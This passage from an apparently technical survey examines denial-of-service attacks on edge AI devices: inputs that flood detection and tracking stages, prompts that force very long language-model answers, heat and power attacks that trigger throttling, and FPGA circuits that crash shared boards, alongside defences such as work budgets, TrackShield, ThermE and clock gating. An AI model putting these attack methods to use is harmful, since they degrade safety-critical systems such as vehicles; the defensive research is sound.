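where f is the share of the normal time that the stage takes and k is how many times slower it becomes. A stage that takes 5% of the time and slows 20-fold makes the whole system 0.95 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 times slower. Working backwards from the AGX Orin's figures, tracking normally took about 8% of the time there.

Whether a slowdown of 1.95 matters depends on the slack. A system that normally needs 15 ms per frame would take 29 ms and still meet a 33 ms deadline, but one that normally needs 20 ms would take 39 ms and miss it. Turning the formula round gives the slowdown that an attacker has to reach in the one stage:

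k needed = 1 + (deadline ÷ normal time − 1) ÷ f

The value needed is 25 for the 15 ms system and 14 for the 20 ms system. If a ceiling on the number of candidates or tracks keeps k below that value, the attack cannot cause a late frame by itself. The total time also grows by a smaller factor than the number of items. The survey describes an attack called Groundswell that multiplied the candidates for NMS by 188 on a desktop RTX 3090 but raised the total time only from 15.2 to 41.4 ms.

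The formula does not apply when stages overlap. Suppose the GPU spends 36 ms detecting objects in one frame while the CPU spends 3 ms tracking those from the previous frame. Tracking could take up to 12 times as long without reducing the frame rate. But if it took 140 ms, throughput would drop from about 28 frames per second to 7.

### Other models that do variable work

**Sparse activations.** Many of the values inside a neural network are zero, and some specialised chips save time and energy by skipping them. An attacker can choose inputs that leave fewer zeros. Ordinary GPU programs generally do not skip zeros, so the attack matters less on a Jetson than on a chip that does. The effect on image models also seems small. According to Gu and colleagues, one later study found an energy increase of at most about 3% on the image classifiers it tested.

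**Early exits.** Some networks can stop partway through if the confidence of their prediction is high enough. An attacker can alter an input so that confidence stays low and the network runs to the end. The survey describes a test of this attack, DeepSloth, on a network whose first part ran on an edge device and the rest in the cloud. The attack sent 96% or 99.97% of inputs to the cloud, depending on the dataset, and raised the average response time from 0.5 or 7.4 ms to about 11 ms. If many devices share the cloud server, the extra load can also delay users whose inputs are unaltered.

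A short prompt can require a lot of computation if it leads to a long answer, because a language model does roughly one step of work for every token it writes. A long answer also fills the KV cache. An 8-billion-weight model on the DGX Spark took about 70 ms per token, so a 500-token answer would take 35 seconds and a 10,000-token answer almost 12 minutes. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that prompts that cause very long answers could cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal, though the test used a server with 16 accelerators rather than an edge device.

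Attackers may want to drain a device's battery rather than slow the device down. The survey cites NMTSloth, a study of translation models in which slightly altered inputs drained a mobile device's battery more than 30 times as much as normal inputs. Changing a single character or token increased running time on a CPU by 85% to 3,153%. Loose limits on output length were part of the problem, as 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models allowed outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, far longer than a typical translation.

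### Work budgets

A work budget is a fixed limit on how many items a stage may process for one input. The limit applies equally to attacks and busy scenes, so an attacker cannot get past it by disguising the input.

A limit on candidates has to come before NMS to reduce the number of comparisons NMS makes. If 20,000 candidates enter NMS and the software then keeps only the best 300 detections, NMS may already have made up to 200 million comparisons. If the software instead passes only the 1,000 most confident candidates to NMS, the maximum is about 500,000. The 300-detection limit still helps the tracker, which receives fewer detections per frame. Gu and colleagues found no published measurement of how well a limit before NMS works under attack.

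A server that stops a language model after 500 output tokens limits both the length of the answer and the work of writing it, because each token takes a step of computation. The server still has to process the whole prompt, so prompt length needs its own limit. An instruction in the prompt to be brief doesn't enforce a limit, because the model may ignore it and an attacker can remove it.

TrackShield limits the work done inside the tracker. ByteTrack matches tracks to detections in three rounds, and TrackShield caps the number of tracks and the number of detections before each round. The researchers set the caps at levels that 99% of frames in ordinary video stay within. On the main video, the caps allowed at most 564 comparisons per frame. Without them, 1,678 tracks and 500 detections could require more than 800,000.

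With the caps alone, tracking time under attack fell from 139.90 to 12.62 ms, but 80% of frames were still late because the pipeline normally needs about 39 of its 50 ms. When TrackShield also deleted tracks that looked false, tracking time fell to 6.27 ms and late frames to 0.7%. The defence took about 1 ms per frame.

A cap on processing reduces the load only on the stages that come after it. In another test on the Jetson, the tracker also ran a small network on every detection to recognise objects by their appearance. Under attack, tracking took 26.65 seconds per frame without TrackShield and 10.94 seconds with it. Almost all of those 10.94 seconds went on this network, which ran before the caps took effect.

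Cleaning up the image before it reaches the detector would protect every later stage. In the EVADE tests, both JPEG compression and a purifier based on an image-generating model removed most of the false detections. But running such a purifier on every frame would heavily load an edge board, and an attacker who expects the cleaning may be able to work around it. The survey describes GateDrain, an attack on systems that answer easy inputs on the device and send uncertain ones to the cloud. After its designers adapted it to the cleaning, it defeated all twelve simple clean-up methods they tried.

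### Real objects that a budget drops

Most budgets keep the detections with the highest confidence, whether or not the objects are real. An attacker who knows this can try to give false objects higher scores than real ones. If this works, the device still finishes on time but discards detections of real objects, such as pedestrians.

In TrackShield's results for an attacked video with 12,075 labelled boxes around real people, the tracker missed 8,263 of those boxes without the defence and 12,047 with it, while the number of false boxes fell from 189,508 to 44 or fewer. Gu and colleagues argue that poor output delivered on time at least gives a backup system the chance to react, whereas a stalled pipeline leaves the vehicle acting on old information. But this output is almost the same as what the vehicle's path-planning software would receive on an empty street. The tracker would need to report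 that it is discarding detections so that the vehicle slows down.

Budgets can also drop real objects when there is no attack. At its normal setting, TrackShield lowered accuracy on ordinary video by about one point. At a more sensitive setting, it deleted so many new tracks that missed boxes rose from 3,860 to 9,938.

TrackFlood tested a simpler budget, a cap on the number of detections passed to the tracker. With RT-DETR, a cap of 10 reduced the slowdown from 1.08× to 1.01× but let through only 42% of the detections in unaltered frames. That loss isn't worthwhile, because the small pattern had caused no late frames with ByteTrack. A cap of 40 kept 97% of the detections but left the slowdown almost unchanged, at 1.07×. The cap of 40 is probably better used against a much larger flood, which it would stop.

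The right cap therefore depends on the location. An operator can measure the busiest ordinary traffic at a junction and set the cap somewhat above it, if the device can process that many objects in time. If it can't, the device will fail on a crowded day even without an attack, and it needs a faster tracker or a lower frame rate.

A frame can be late even if every stage stays within its own time budget. If a system has 15 ms of slack and its budgets allow NMS, tracking and path planning 10 ms of extra work each, an attacker can use all 30 ms and make the frame 15 ms late. The combined limits must fit within the deadline, and Gu and colleagues found no defence that researchers had tested in this way across a whole system.

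## How do heat and power limits slow a device, and does thermal control protect it?

A work budget guarantees a finishing time only while the chip keeps its normal clock speed. If heat halves the clock speed, arithmetic that took 20 ms per frame takes 40 ms. Any program that keeps a chip busy also heats it, so an attacker who can run code on the device can slow a model without changing its inputs.

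### From load to a lower clock

A chip's switching power is P = α × C × V² × f, where α is the share of circuits that switch in each clock cycle, C is capacitance, V is voltage and f is clock frequency. A hostile program raises α by giving work to circuits that would otherwise be idle. It often raises V and f too, because the device's software runs a lightly loaded chip slowly and speeds it up when work arrives.

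Almost all of this power turns into heat. Once the temperature has stopped rising,

chip temperature = air temperature + θ × P

where θ, the thermal resistance, is the number of degrees by which the chip warms for each watt. A better heat sink or a faster fan lowers θ. NVIDIA's *Jetson AGX Orin Series Thermal Design Guide* (2022) works through a case in which the board uses 50 W in air at 50 °C and the chip has to stay at 97 °C. That requires a θ of (97 − 50) ÷ 50 = 0.94 °C per watt, of which the board itself accounts for 0.36 and the heat sink for 0.58.

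The table applies the same θ to an imaginary roadside box. The model and other ordinary software use 30 W, and a hostile program adds 20 W. The hot-day air temperature is plausible for a closed box in the sun. *ThermE* (Lu, Wang and Liu, 2026) cites 61 to 80 °C for a car boot in direct sunlight, and self-driving vehicles often carry their computers in the boot.

| | Air in the box | Chip at 30 W | Chip at 50 W |
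|---|---|---|---|
| Mild day | 25 °C | 53 °C | 72 °C |
| Hot day | 60 °C | 88 °C | 107 °C |

On the mild day, the extra heat doesn't slow the clock. On the hot day, a Jetson Orin starts lowering its clocks at 99 °C, so the chip never settles at 107 °C. To stay at 99 °C, it has to cut its power by 17%, to (99 − 60) ÷ 0.94, or about 41 W. If the voltage can fall in proportion to the clock speed, power falls with the cube of the clock speed, and a clock about 6% lower is enough. If the voltage is already at its minimum, the clock has to fall by the full 17%. The real clock reduction would be somewhat larger, because leakage and components that keep their own clock speed use part of the 50 W.

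A chip also gets hotter when its heat is concentrated in one area. NVIDIA's figure of 0.36 °C per watt is for work spread evenly across the chip, and it rises to 0.77 °C per watt when the work is concentrated in a small area, such as the CPU. With the same heat sink, 30 W then warms the chip by about 40 °C instead of 28 °C.

A slowdown from heat typically begins minutes after the load does, because the heat sink has to warm up first, and it continues after the load ends. The competing program in the roadside video test, by contrast, cut the frame rate at once.

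### What a Jetson does as it heats up

Temperature sensors across the chip have trip points, which are temperatures that trigger a response. NVIDIA's *Jetson Orin Nano Series, Jetson Orin NX Series, and Jetson AGX Orin*, a guide for developers, gives these for the Orin boards:

| Chip temperature | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 99 °C | The fan speeds up as the chip warms |
| 99 °C | Software lowers the maximum CPU, GPU and memory clocks step by step |
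| 103 °C | Firmware cuts the clocks sharply |
| 104.5 °C | The operating system saves its state and shuts down |
| 105 °C | The hardware forces a shutdown or reset |

The thresholds on the industrial version of the AGX Orin are 13 °C higher, which gives it considerably more room in a hot enclosure.

After a forced reset, the AGX Orin restarts by itself, according to the thermal design guide. If the hostile program launches at startup, the device can overheat and reset again. Some boards have a backup sensor that activates at 107 °C and blocks a restart until the board has cooled by about 10 °C. If the board can't cool enough, someone has to unplug it, which may mean a trip to the site.

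A shutdown should be rare on a device with adequate cooling. NVIDIA treats a shutdown as a sign of a major fault in the board or its cooling, such as a jammed fan. An attacker who only runs heavy programs is therefore more likely to cause throttling than a shutdown. There may be exceptions. A user in the forum thread *Max ambient temperature for Orin AGX Dev Kit 60W* describes a crash at 48 °C with no throttling beforehand. A reply suggested power consumption as a possible cause, but the thread does not establish the cause.

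The boards also limit power directly, which can slow a device even when it is cool. On the standard 8 GB Orin Nano, the firmware cuts the CPU and GPU clocks by 50% when average power exceeds 15 W, and by 87.5% when power briefly exceeds 20 W. In the faster "Super" configuration, the limit is 25 W and the cut is 50%. Such a cut probably explains why two models on separate halves of an Orin Nano slowed each other down.

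An 87.5% cut in clock speed leaves one eighth of it, so a calculation that takes 5 ms at full speed takes 40 ms. That is too slow to keep up with a camera that delivers a frame every 33 ms. NVIDIA expects such cuts to be rare and brief with ordinary software, but a hostile program could draw high power for as long as it runs.

By default, NVIDIA's software for vehicles only notifies a separate safety controller when an Orin or Thor chip overheats, and does not shut the chip down, according to NVIDIA's *Thermal Shutdown*. Its safety builds also lack hardware-based throttling, according to NVIDIA's *Thermal Management*. Presumably this is because suddenly losing computing power at speed can be more dangerous than a hot chip. The vehicle's maker has to decide how the car responds to the warning.

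### Why throttling can complete the attack

Throttling protects the chip well, but it lowers the GPU's clock regardless of which program produced the heat. This slows both the model and the hostile program, but only the model has a deadline. The attacker may even benefit, because the lower clock keeps the device from shutting down and allows the attack to continue.

An attacker can heat the GPU without having access to it. The CPU, GPU and memory of a Jetson AGX Orin share one heat sink. Lu and colleagues found that the GPU warmed by 0.72 °C for every 1 °C rise in the CPU when only the CPU was working, and that the CPU warmed by 0.86 °C for every 1 °C rise in the GPU when only the GPU was working. A program that heats the CPU by 30 °C therefore warms the GPU by about 22 °C, which could be enough to start throttling on a hot day.

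A fairer response would be to slow only the hostile program's share of the GPU, but NVIDIA's guide describes no such control for the Orin boards. The boards' clock limits apply to the whole GPU. Some power modes also switch off part of the GPU, but this affects every program, and changing to such a mode can require a reboot. On a larger GPU, slowing only the hostile program would depend on whether the GPU can set a separate clock for each partition.

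### Devices under sustained load

Two studies ran ordinary language models continuously, without an attacker, and recorded the effects of heat. *Seeing at the Edge* (Liao, Kondle and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model that answers questions about images on a Raspberry Pi 5, a low-cost single-board computer, and on a Jetson Orin Nano. Each session lasted 30 minutes in a room at about 20 °C, with the fans on. Lu and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model for 150 minutes on a Jetson AGX Orin in a heated chamber.

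| Processor | Air | Chip temperature | Throttling began | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5, CPU | 20 °C | 83–86 °C | After 14–17 minutes | 24% fewer tokens per second |
| Raspberry Pi 5, separate AI chip | 20 °C | 53–56 °C | Never | None |
| Jetson Orin Nano, GPU | 20 °C | 62–65 °C | Far below its limit | No thermal slowdown expected |
| Jetson AGX Orin, GPU | 48 °C | About 98 °C | After 22 minutes | First token took up to 2.4 times as long |

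The Pi's CPU slowed from about 5.8 tokens per second at first to 4.4 at the end. At the slower speed, a typical 120-token answer would take 27 seconds instead of 21. That is a nuisance for someone waiting for an answer, but the slowdown would be serious for a system with less than 24% spare throughput.

On the AGX Orin, the first throttling step lowered the GPU's clock by 6.7% and lengthened response times by about 7%. After 45 minutes or more, the wait for the first token was 2.43 times its normal length, while each later token took 1.11 times as long as normal, probably because reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, whereas writing tokens depends mainly on memory bandwidth. A lower GPU clock would slow an image model limited by arithmetic more than the later-token times suggest. The clocks recovered only after a restart, but the load had continued throughout, so the test doesn't show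 whether stopping the load would have restored them.

Degraded images alone did not overheat the Jetson Nano in Pasandideh and colleagues' tests, and its GPU was only about 24% busy.

*An Empirical Study of Thermal Attacks on Edge Platforms* (Duchatellier, Holmes and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing a deliberate heat attack on a single edge device. The study used a standard stress-testing program to represent the attacker on a Raspberry Pi 4. With a fan running, four minutes of this load more than doubled the board's power consumption, and the chip then took over four minutes to cool. An attacker could therefore stop before anyone looked for the cause, and the device would still be hot.

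With the fan and heat sinks removed, ordinary AI programs heated the chip to between 79 and 88 °C, and its clock at times fell from 1,500 to about 600 MHz. The study reports similar observations on a Jetson TX2 and a Google Coral, two boards with AI accelerators, but gives no figures for them. The measured drop was much larger than Liao and colleagues saw on a cooled Pi 5, and few operators would deploy a board without cooling. The study is therefore weak evidence of how much a deliberate heat attack would slow inference on an edge GPU.

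### Heating a shared edge data centre

Heat can also spread between servers. Small edge data centres, such as those beside mobile-phone masts, often house servers that belong to several companies and share one cooling system. *Heat Behind the Meter* (Shao, Islam and Ren, 2021) examines how one of these companies could overload the shared cooling.

The operator of such a site normally measures each tenant's power use and assumes that heat output equals it, because servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. But a battery inside a server can supply extra power during an attack, so the server gives off more heat than the meter indicates. When the other tenants are busy, this extra heat pushes the total above what the cooling system can remove, and the air entering every server gets warmer.

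Shao and colleagues simulated this for a site with 8 kW of capacity, where the attacker rented a tenth of it:

1. An extra kilowatt of heat warmed the incoming air from 27 to 32 °C in less than four minutes.
2. After two minutes above 32 °C, the operator declared an emergency and every tenant had to limit its servers to 60% of their maximum power for five minutes.
3. When the attacker repeated this at well-chosen times, emergencies took up as much as about 3% of the year, or some 260 hours.
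4. A stronger attack kept heating the air even after the limit took effect. At 45 °C, the site shut down.

Like throttling on a single chip, the 60% limit also slows down innocent tenants. Shao and colleagues estimate that repeated attacks cost the other tenants more than $60,000 a year, though the figure depends heavily on what those tenants run.

The yearly results come from simulation. The researchers checked their heat model against a rack of 14 real servers and found a close match, but did not carry out the full attack at a working site. An attacker would need to become a paying tenant, install modified servers and go undetected during repeated emergencies. The researchers say an operator can detect and stop such attacks fairly easily by inspecting arriving servers for batteries or by measuring the temperature and flow of the air leaving each one. An operator can also cool the incoming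 air to 20 °C instead of 27 °C, which leaves more margin but uses more energy all year.

In *Reduced Cooling Redundancy*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) studied heat attacks in large data centres. They found that the attacks could slow victims' servers, create local hotspots and even lead to cooling failures. A small site probably has less cooling margin, because one tenant can produce a much larger share of the total heat.

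### Predicting heat with ThermE

Ordinary throttling waits until the chip is almost too hot. ThermE, the system that Lu and colleagues built on top of vLLM, tries to act earlier. Every two seconds it does roughly the following:

1. It estimates how much heat the CPU, GPU and memory will produce, based on the language model, the waiting requests and several possible clock settings.
2. It forecasts the chip's temperature for up to about a minute ahead under each setting, taking into account heat left over from earlier work.
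3. It rejects settings that would cross a hard temperature limit, and chooses the one that best balances response times against remaining thermal margin.
4. It applies that setting, together with a cap on how many tokens vLLM may process in the next interval.

The researchers compared it with ordinary vLLM by running a 14-billion-parameter model on a Jetson AGX Orin in 65 °C air. The table shows the response times that 95% of requests stayed within.

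| | Ordinary vLLM | With ThermE |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for first token | 8.9 s | 5.3 s |
| Time per later token | 231 ms | 203 ms |
| Whole request | 30.7 s | 26.7 s |
| Requests that missed their targets | 31.4% | 5.7% |
| GPU power | 16.6 W | 24.8 W |
| CPU power | 2.4 W | 1.7 W |
| First throttling | After 63.1 s | After 29.7 s |

ThermE missed its targets less than half as often as the best other method tested, which missed 12.3%. However, the last row shows that ThermE reached throttling sooner than ordinary vLLM and ran hotter. It improved service by using the available margin more effectively, largely by giving more power to the GPU and less to the CPU. In a three-hour test that imitated a hot car boot, it kept the chip near 96 °C and completed 2,448 requests without a steady decline in speed.

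Running close to the temperature limit is useful for a busy device in a hot place, but it leaves little margin for a sudden hostile load. At 96 °C, a device is only 3 °C below the point where it throttles, and ThermE's temperature forecasts were off by almost 2 °C on average.

ThermE would also have trouble with a hostile program outside vLLM. It could measure the extra heat through its sensors but could not predict it from the list of waiting requests. ThermE can adjust only the whole chip's clocks and the amount of work vLLM does, so it would offset the attacker's heat by slowing the language model it was meant to protect. The researchers did not test this. They note that the heat model must be recalibrated whenever the hardware or cooling changes.

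### Power caps and targeted limits

A permanent power cap makes the device's speed predictable. On the hot day in the example above, a 30 W cap would keep the chip at about 88 °C whatever program was running, so thermal throttling would never begin. The operator can then check in advance that the model meets its deadlines at the lower speed. The cap does not stop a hostile program from taking GPU time, so the model still needs protection from programs that compete for it.

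A lower power mode can slow a model considerably. On the 64 GB AGX Orin, the 30 W mode uses half of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors at up to 612 MHz, while the 50 W mode uses all of them at up to 816 MHz. A model limited by arithmetic would take about 2.7 times as long in the 30 W mode. Language models slow down less. In one of Lu and colleagues' tests, a lower clock setting reduced power by 36% and more than doubled the time before throttling, but each token took only 17% longer. NVIDIA warns operators who write their own settings that too low a limit on the memory clock can cause failures.

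Reducing only the suspect program's share of the work would slow that program instead of the ordinary software. The operating system can limit a program's CPU time or pause it, and the GPU does less work when the program launches fewer kernels. On the hot day, the device can sustain about 41 W and the ordinary software needs 30 W, so the hostile program would have to drop from 20 W to about 11 W. Letting it run a little over half the time would be enough, because the heat sink evens out short bursts.

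This is probably the best thermal response on a Jetson, since the clock control cannot target a single program. But the operator first has to know which program to limit. Duchatellier and colleagues found that ordinary AI programs could draw about as much power as a simulated attack, so a rule based on power alone could easily pause the wrong program. The device also stays warm for some minutes after the limit takes effect. None of the studies above measured how well such a limit protects a model.

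### Shedding or moving work

If the operator can't identify the source of the heat, the model can do less work, for instance by processing fewer frames or refusing some requests. Suppose 10 of the model's 30 W are idle power, which the device uses even when it has no frames to process. To make room for the hostile program's 20 W on the hot day, the model would have to cut its remaining 20 W to about 11 W, or roughly 17 frames per second instead of 30. This is better than a queue of late frames, but the attack still partly succeeds, and a program that then draws even more power could force a further cut.

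Liao and colleagues attached a separate AI chip with its own memory to a Raspberry Pi, and the board stayed about 30 °C cooler than when the CPU ran the model. With a stress program running on every CPU core, token generation slowed by 45% on the CPU but only 12% on the AI chip. The two versions used different software and number formats, so the change of chip alone may not account for these differences.

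The benefit of moving work to a second processor depends on where that processor is. On a Jetson, the GPU and CPU share a heat sink, so moving work to the CPU doesn't take the heat elsewhere, and the CPU would usually be much slower. A separate device avoids the shared heat, but helps only if the network can carry the data and return an answer before the deadline.

### Better cooling

Better cooling doesn't slow any program or require anyone to find the attacker. In the hot-day example, the chip stays below 99 °C at 50 W if the total thermal resistance is less than (99 − 60) ÷ 50 = 0.78 °C per watt. NVIDIA also requires the metal plate on top of the board to stay below 80 °C, a slightly stricter limit here. To meet it, the heat sink would need a resistance of about 0.40 °C per watt or less, compared with 0.58 in NVIDIA's example.

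Simple changes to cooling may help. The Orin Nano's quiet default fan setting reaches full speed only when the chip averages about 95 °C, while an alternative setting does so at about 70 °C. The extra noise may not matter at a roadside. On the Raspberry Pi 4, a fan running at constant speed cut the running time of an image-recognition program by over 30% compared with no cooling.

Cooling has to handle the highest power that any program can draw on the hottest day, not just the model's usual load. It also has to keep working as the device ages, because dust on a heat sink or a worn fan raises the thermal resistance θ. A device that was safe when new can then throttle under the same load.

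## How can one user crash a shared FPGA, and does cutting the clock stop it?

On a shared FPGA, one user's circuit can crash the whole board by disturbing its power supply, sometimes within tens of microseconds. A heat attack, by comparison, takes minutes to slow a device. The operator can cut the clock signal to that user's part of the chip. This has stopped crashes in tests, but it fails against circuits that do not need a clock.

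### How users share an FPGA

Users can take turns with the whole chip, or several can use it at once. For simultaneous use, the operator first loads a fixed circuit, often called the shell, which supplies clock signals and handles external communication. Each user then loads a bitstream into a separate region while the other regions keep running. The regions share no wires, but they all draw power from the same supply.

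Unrelated users rarely share an FPGA in this way. *DoS-FPGA* (Nassar, Machauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that commercial platforms have largely not adopted such sharing, partly because of security concerns. *Adversarial Voltage Transients in Multi-Tenant FPGA Environments* (Gerber, 2025) notes that cloud providers do not yet sell it. Neither paper gives a figure for edge devices. Sharing is probably even rarer on small boards, which have little room for a second user. AI@EDGE's intrusion detector alone used more than half the logic on a ZCU104. Larger near-edge cards have more room.

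An edge device is more likely to combine circuits from several suppliers. For example, a company that builds roadside cameras might buy a video decoder and load it next to its own AI accelerator. If the supplier has hidden a hostile circuit in the decoder, that circuit can disturb the power supply just as a co-tenant's could. Provelengios, Holcomb and Tessier (2021) point out in *Mitigating Voltage Attacks in Multi-Tenant FPGAs* that such an attack is already possible, though they knew of no reported case.

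### Competition for memory and data links

Each region has its own logic, multipliers and on-chip memory, so a co-tenant cannot occupy them the way it can occupy a GPU's SMs. But the regions usually share the board's main memory and its link to the CPU. As on a GPU, a co-tenant that uses most of the memory bandwidth can delay the loading of an accelerator's weights enough that the accelerator misses a deadline.

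The size of this effect on a real shared FPGA is unclear because researchers have concentrated on voltage attacks. The closest measurement is the simulated test of a fixed neural-network accelerator, in which competing CPU programs made YOLOv3 take up to 2.5 times as long.

La, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *Denial-of-Service on FPGA-based Cloud Infrastructures*, explain that users' circuits on cloud FPGAs can reach memory and the host computer only through the shell. An edge operator with the same arrangement could have the shell limit each region's traffic, and a hostile circuit could not bypass the limit.

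The software on a small board may separate users less well. Madabhushi, Kundu and Holcomb (2024), in *Memory Scraping Attack on Xilinx FPGAs*, tested the chip maker's standard Linux tools on a ZCU104. One user could look up where another user's program kept its data, then read what remained in memory after the program ended. The study concerned privacy rather than denial of service, but it suggests operators should not rely on the default software to keep users apart.

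### How a surge in current causes errors

When a circuit suddenly draws more current, the voltage that reaches it falls:

voltage at the circuit = supply voltage − I × R − L × (change in I ÷ time taken)

Here I is the current, R is the resistance of the wiring and L is its inductance, which opposes changes in current. The resistive drop lasts as long as the circuit draws the current, while the inductive drop can be larger but lasts only while the current is rising. A regulator on the board corrects the voltage, but it typically adjusts its output only once every microsecond or two. Between adjustments, small capacitors on the board and in the chip have to supply the extra current.

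Provelengios and colleagues measured both effects on a development board with a Stratix 10, a large Intel FPGA. In the stronger of two attacks, the voltage in the hostile region fell from 0.90 V to 0.80 V, then settled at about 0.86 V, so more than half of the initial drop was temporary. The drop also reached other regions, but it was smaller further from the hostile circuit. An ordinary encryption circuit lowered the voltage by only about 0.01 V.

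Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, but the clock keeps its normal speed. At 200 MHz, a signal has 5 ns to get from one stage of the circuit to the next. If the slowest signal normally takes 4.7 ns and the voltage drop slows it by 10%, it arrives after 5.17 ns, when the next stage has already read an old or incorrect value. Running the circuit at 180 MHz would allow 5.56 ns and prevent this error, but it would make the accelerator 10% slower.

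Such errors can make a model give wrong answers. In a study of deep-learning accelerators on shared FPGAs, Boutros, Hall and Papernot (2020) showed that voltage attacks of this kind were feasible on a Stratix 10 card.

The errors can also outlast the attack. In *Hacking the Fabric*, Chaudhuri, Nassar and colleagues (2024) disturbed the voltage on a small Pynq board while another user's bitstream was loading. This corrupted the configuration, so a neural-network accelerator kept producing wrong results after the attack ended. Reloading the bitstream removes the fault, but the operator has to notice it first. The operator could check for it by running a test image with a known answer after every load.

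A larger disturbance can reset the board or make its regulator shut down, and then the device gives no results at all.

### A crash on an edge board

Gerber tested a voltage attack on a ZCU104, the type of board AI@EDGE used at the far edge. Its chip belongs to the Zynq UltraScale+ family, which Madabhushi and colleagues say Baidu also uses in its self-driving platform. The attack targeted the object detector YOLOv3, running on an AI accelerator design from the chip's maker, Xilinx. A hostile circuit on the same chip repeatedly switched a heavy load on and off.

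The aim was to make the detector give wrong results, but it never did. At lower strengths, every output matched the normal one. At higher strengths, the board typically ran for several more seconds, still with correct outputs, and then crashed. It stopped responding over the network and through its debugging port, and Gerber had to switch the power off and on to recover it.

The regulator that supplies the main part of the chip had shut down. Gerber considers the likely cause to be a protective feature that can turn the regulator off when the voltage goes too high or too low, though the tests did not confirm this. If so, the attack denied service by triggering the board's own protection, much as an attack on a GPU can by triggering thermal throttling.

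On the ZCU104, this regulator supplies both the FPGA logic and the CPU, although the chip allows separate supplies, so the crash also stopped Linux and any management software that might have restarted the board. A small supervisor chip with its own power supply could switch the board off and on without a visit from a technician. It would also have to prevent the hostile design from loading again, or the board would crash repeatedly.

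This is direct evidence that a hostile circuit can crash an edge board running an AI model, but it comes from a single board. Gerber could try only some of the stronger attacks because each crash required a manual restart. The monitor took ten voltage readings a second, far too few to record the brief drops.

### Crashes on rented cloud FPGAs

In 2020, La and colleagues crashed FPGAs at Amazon Web Services (AWS), with the company's permission. Each customer of its F1 service rented a whole FPGA, so the researchers crashed chips they had rented themselves. The main harm was that other customers could not rent those chips for a while. The researchers warn that a disturbance might also reach neighbouring equipment on the same power supply, but they did not test this.

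AWS had four protections:

1. It inspected each design for known problems.
2. It generated the bitstream itself, so customers could not alter it.
3. It let customers load the bitstream only through its own software.
4. It monitored power and temperature while the design ran.

The hostile designs passed inspection, which also got them past the second and third protections. The monitoring system issued a warning at about 85 W and cut the customer's clocks at about 105 W. The test circuit did not depend on those clocks, so it kept drawing more power, and the connection to the machine froze at about 134 W. In the main attack, a sudden demand of 369 or 396 W (the paper gives both figures) crashed the FPGA.

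Without an attack, the researchers could get the same FPGA back within five minutes. After a crash, they waited about an hour on average before they could start another machine, and 22 hours in the worst case, but the paper's abstract gives a maximum of over 200 hours. La and colleagues estimate that 100 attacks on the cheapest type of machine would cost the attacker $14 and AWS $129 in lost rental income.

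La and colleagues published an additional check that detected all the self-oscillating circuits they had tested. It is unclear what AWS changed as a result. In 2024, Nassar, Machauer and colleagues loaded four kinds of hostile circuit onto FPGAs in a research cluster run by AMD, which now owns Xilinx, and the cluster's checks caught none of them. The researchers did not carry out the full attacks there, to avoid causing damage.

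### Checking designs before loading

Checking a design before loading it onto the FPGA can prevent an attack, and the check uses no space on the FPGA if it runs on another computer. La and colleagues' scanner looks for known types of hostile circuit and scores each design for risk. The new version took 90 seconds to check a design that filled a data-centre FPGA. The previous version had not finished checking the same design after 30 hours.

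Other checks use machine learning. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe one that turns a bitstream into an image, which a neural network then classifies. *MaliGNNoma* (2024) uses a graph neural network, which can analyse how a circuit's components connect.

Two projects are more relevant to edge devices. *Real-time ML-based Defense Against Malicious Payload in Reconfigurable Embedded Systems* (2025) examines a bitstream's bytes on a small PYNQ board, so it does not need the original design. *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* (2026) builds the check into the path that carries the bitstream to the FPGA, which reduced the delay from seconds to milliseconds in preliminary tests. Both look for malicious circuits in general, including ones that leak data, so they may be less accurate at detecting power-hammering.

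No check is likely to catch every hostile circuit. Provelengios and colleagues compare these circuits to computer viruses because new ones keep appearing, and some look much like ordinary logic. A strict check can also reject legitimate designs that resemble hostile ones, such as some on-chip temperature sensors. Some checks also require customers to show the operator their designs, which many companies would prefer to keep secret.

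An edge operator can be stricter than a public cloud about who may load a design, for example by accepting only bitstreams digitally signed by an approved supplier. La and colleagues consider this kind of secure loading useful for closed systems, but unsuitable for a cloud service that has to be easy for many customers to use. Gerber suggests a compromise for clouds where shared FPGAs run only the provider's own designs and customers with custom designs rent a whole chip.

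A signature proves where a bitstream came from, but an approved supplier may have unknowingly included a hostile circuit from someone else. The operator should therefore scan signed designs too.

### Finding the attack with voltage sensors

If a hostile design passes the checks, the operator may have only microseconds to stop it. An FPGA's built-in voltage sensors typically take about a millisecond per reading, so the board could crash between readings. Provelengios and colleagues built faster sensors from the FPGA's own logic. Each counts how often a small circuit switches in a fixed time, and a lower count means a lower voltage.

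The voltage is lowest near the hostile circuit, so the sensors also show where the attack comes from. Estimates from 10 sensors often pointed to the wrong part of the chip, while those from 50 or more began to fall within the hostile area. To tell four large regions apart, the researchers needed only 36. Their system works like this:

1. Every 5 µs, a processor on the chip adds up the counts from the nine sensors in each region.
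2. It divides each total by the region's normal total.
3. If the result is 0.93 or less, it cuts the clock to that region.

Without this system, the test attack crashed the board every time. With it, the board survived all 1,000 attempts, and the other regions' clocks kept running. The system took 9.95 µs on average to respond.

The sensors used less than 0.1% of the chip's logic, and the circuits connecting the processor to the rest of the system used about 2%. The same circuits would take up a larger share of a small edge FPGA. The threshold may also need adjusting as the temperature changes, which matters more in a roadside box than in a laboratory at 24 °C.

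Gerber proposes using a security monitor built into every Zynq UltraScale+ chip. It checks the supply voltage and can lock the chip down if the voltage leaves a set range. This would need no extra logic, but Gerber did not test it as a defence, and it may react too slowly. A full lockdown would also stop every user on the chip, so the attacker would still have denied them service.

### Limits of cutting the clock

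Clock gating stopped the attack in those 1,000 trials because the hostile circuit relied on a clock the operator controlled. Clock gating does not stop a self-oscillating circuit, which produces its own switching signal. The AWS test had already shown this weakness, and Provelengios and colleagues acknowledge that their system shares it. Their sensors would still detect such a circuit, so the operator could ban the user afterwards.

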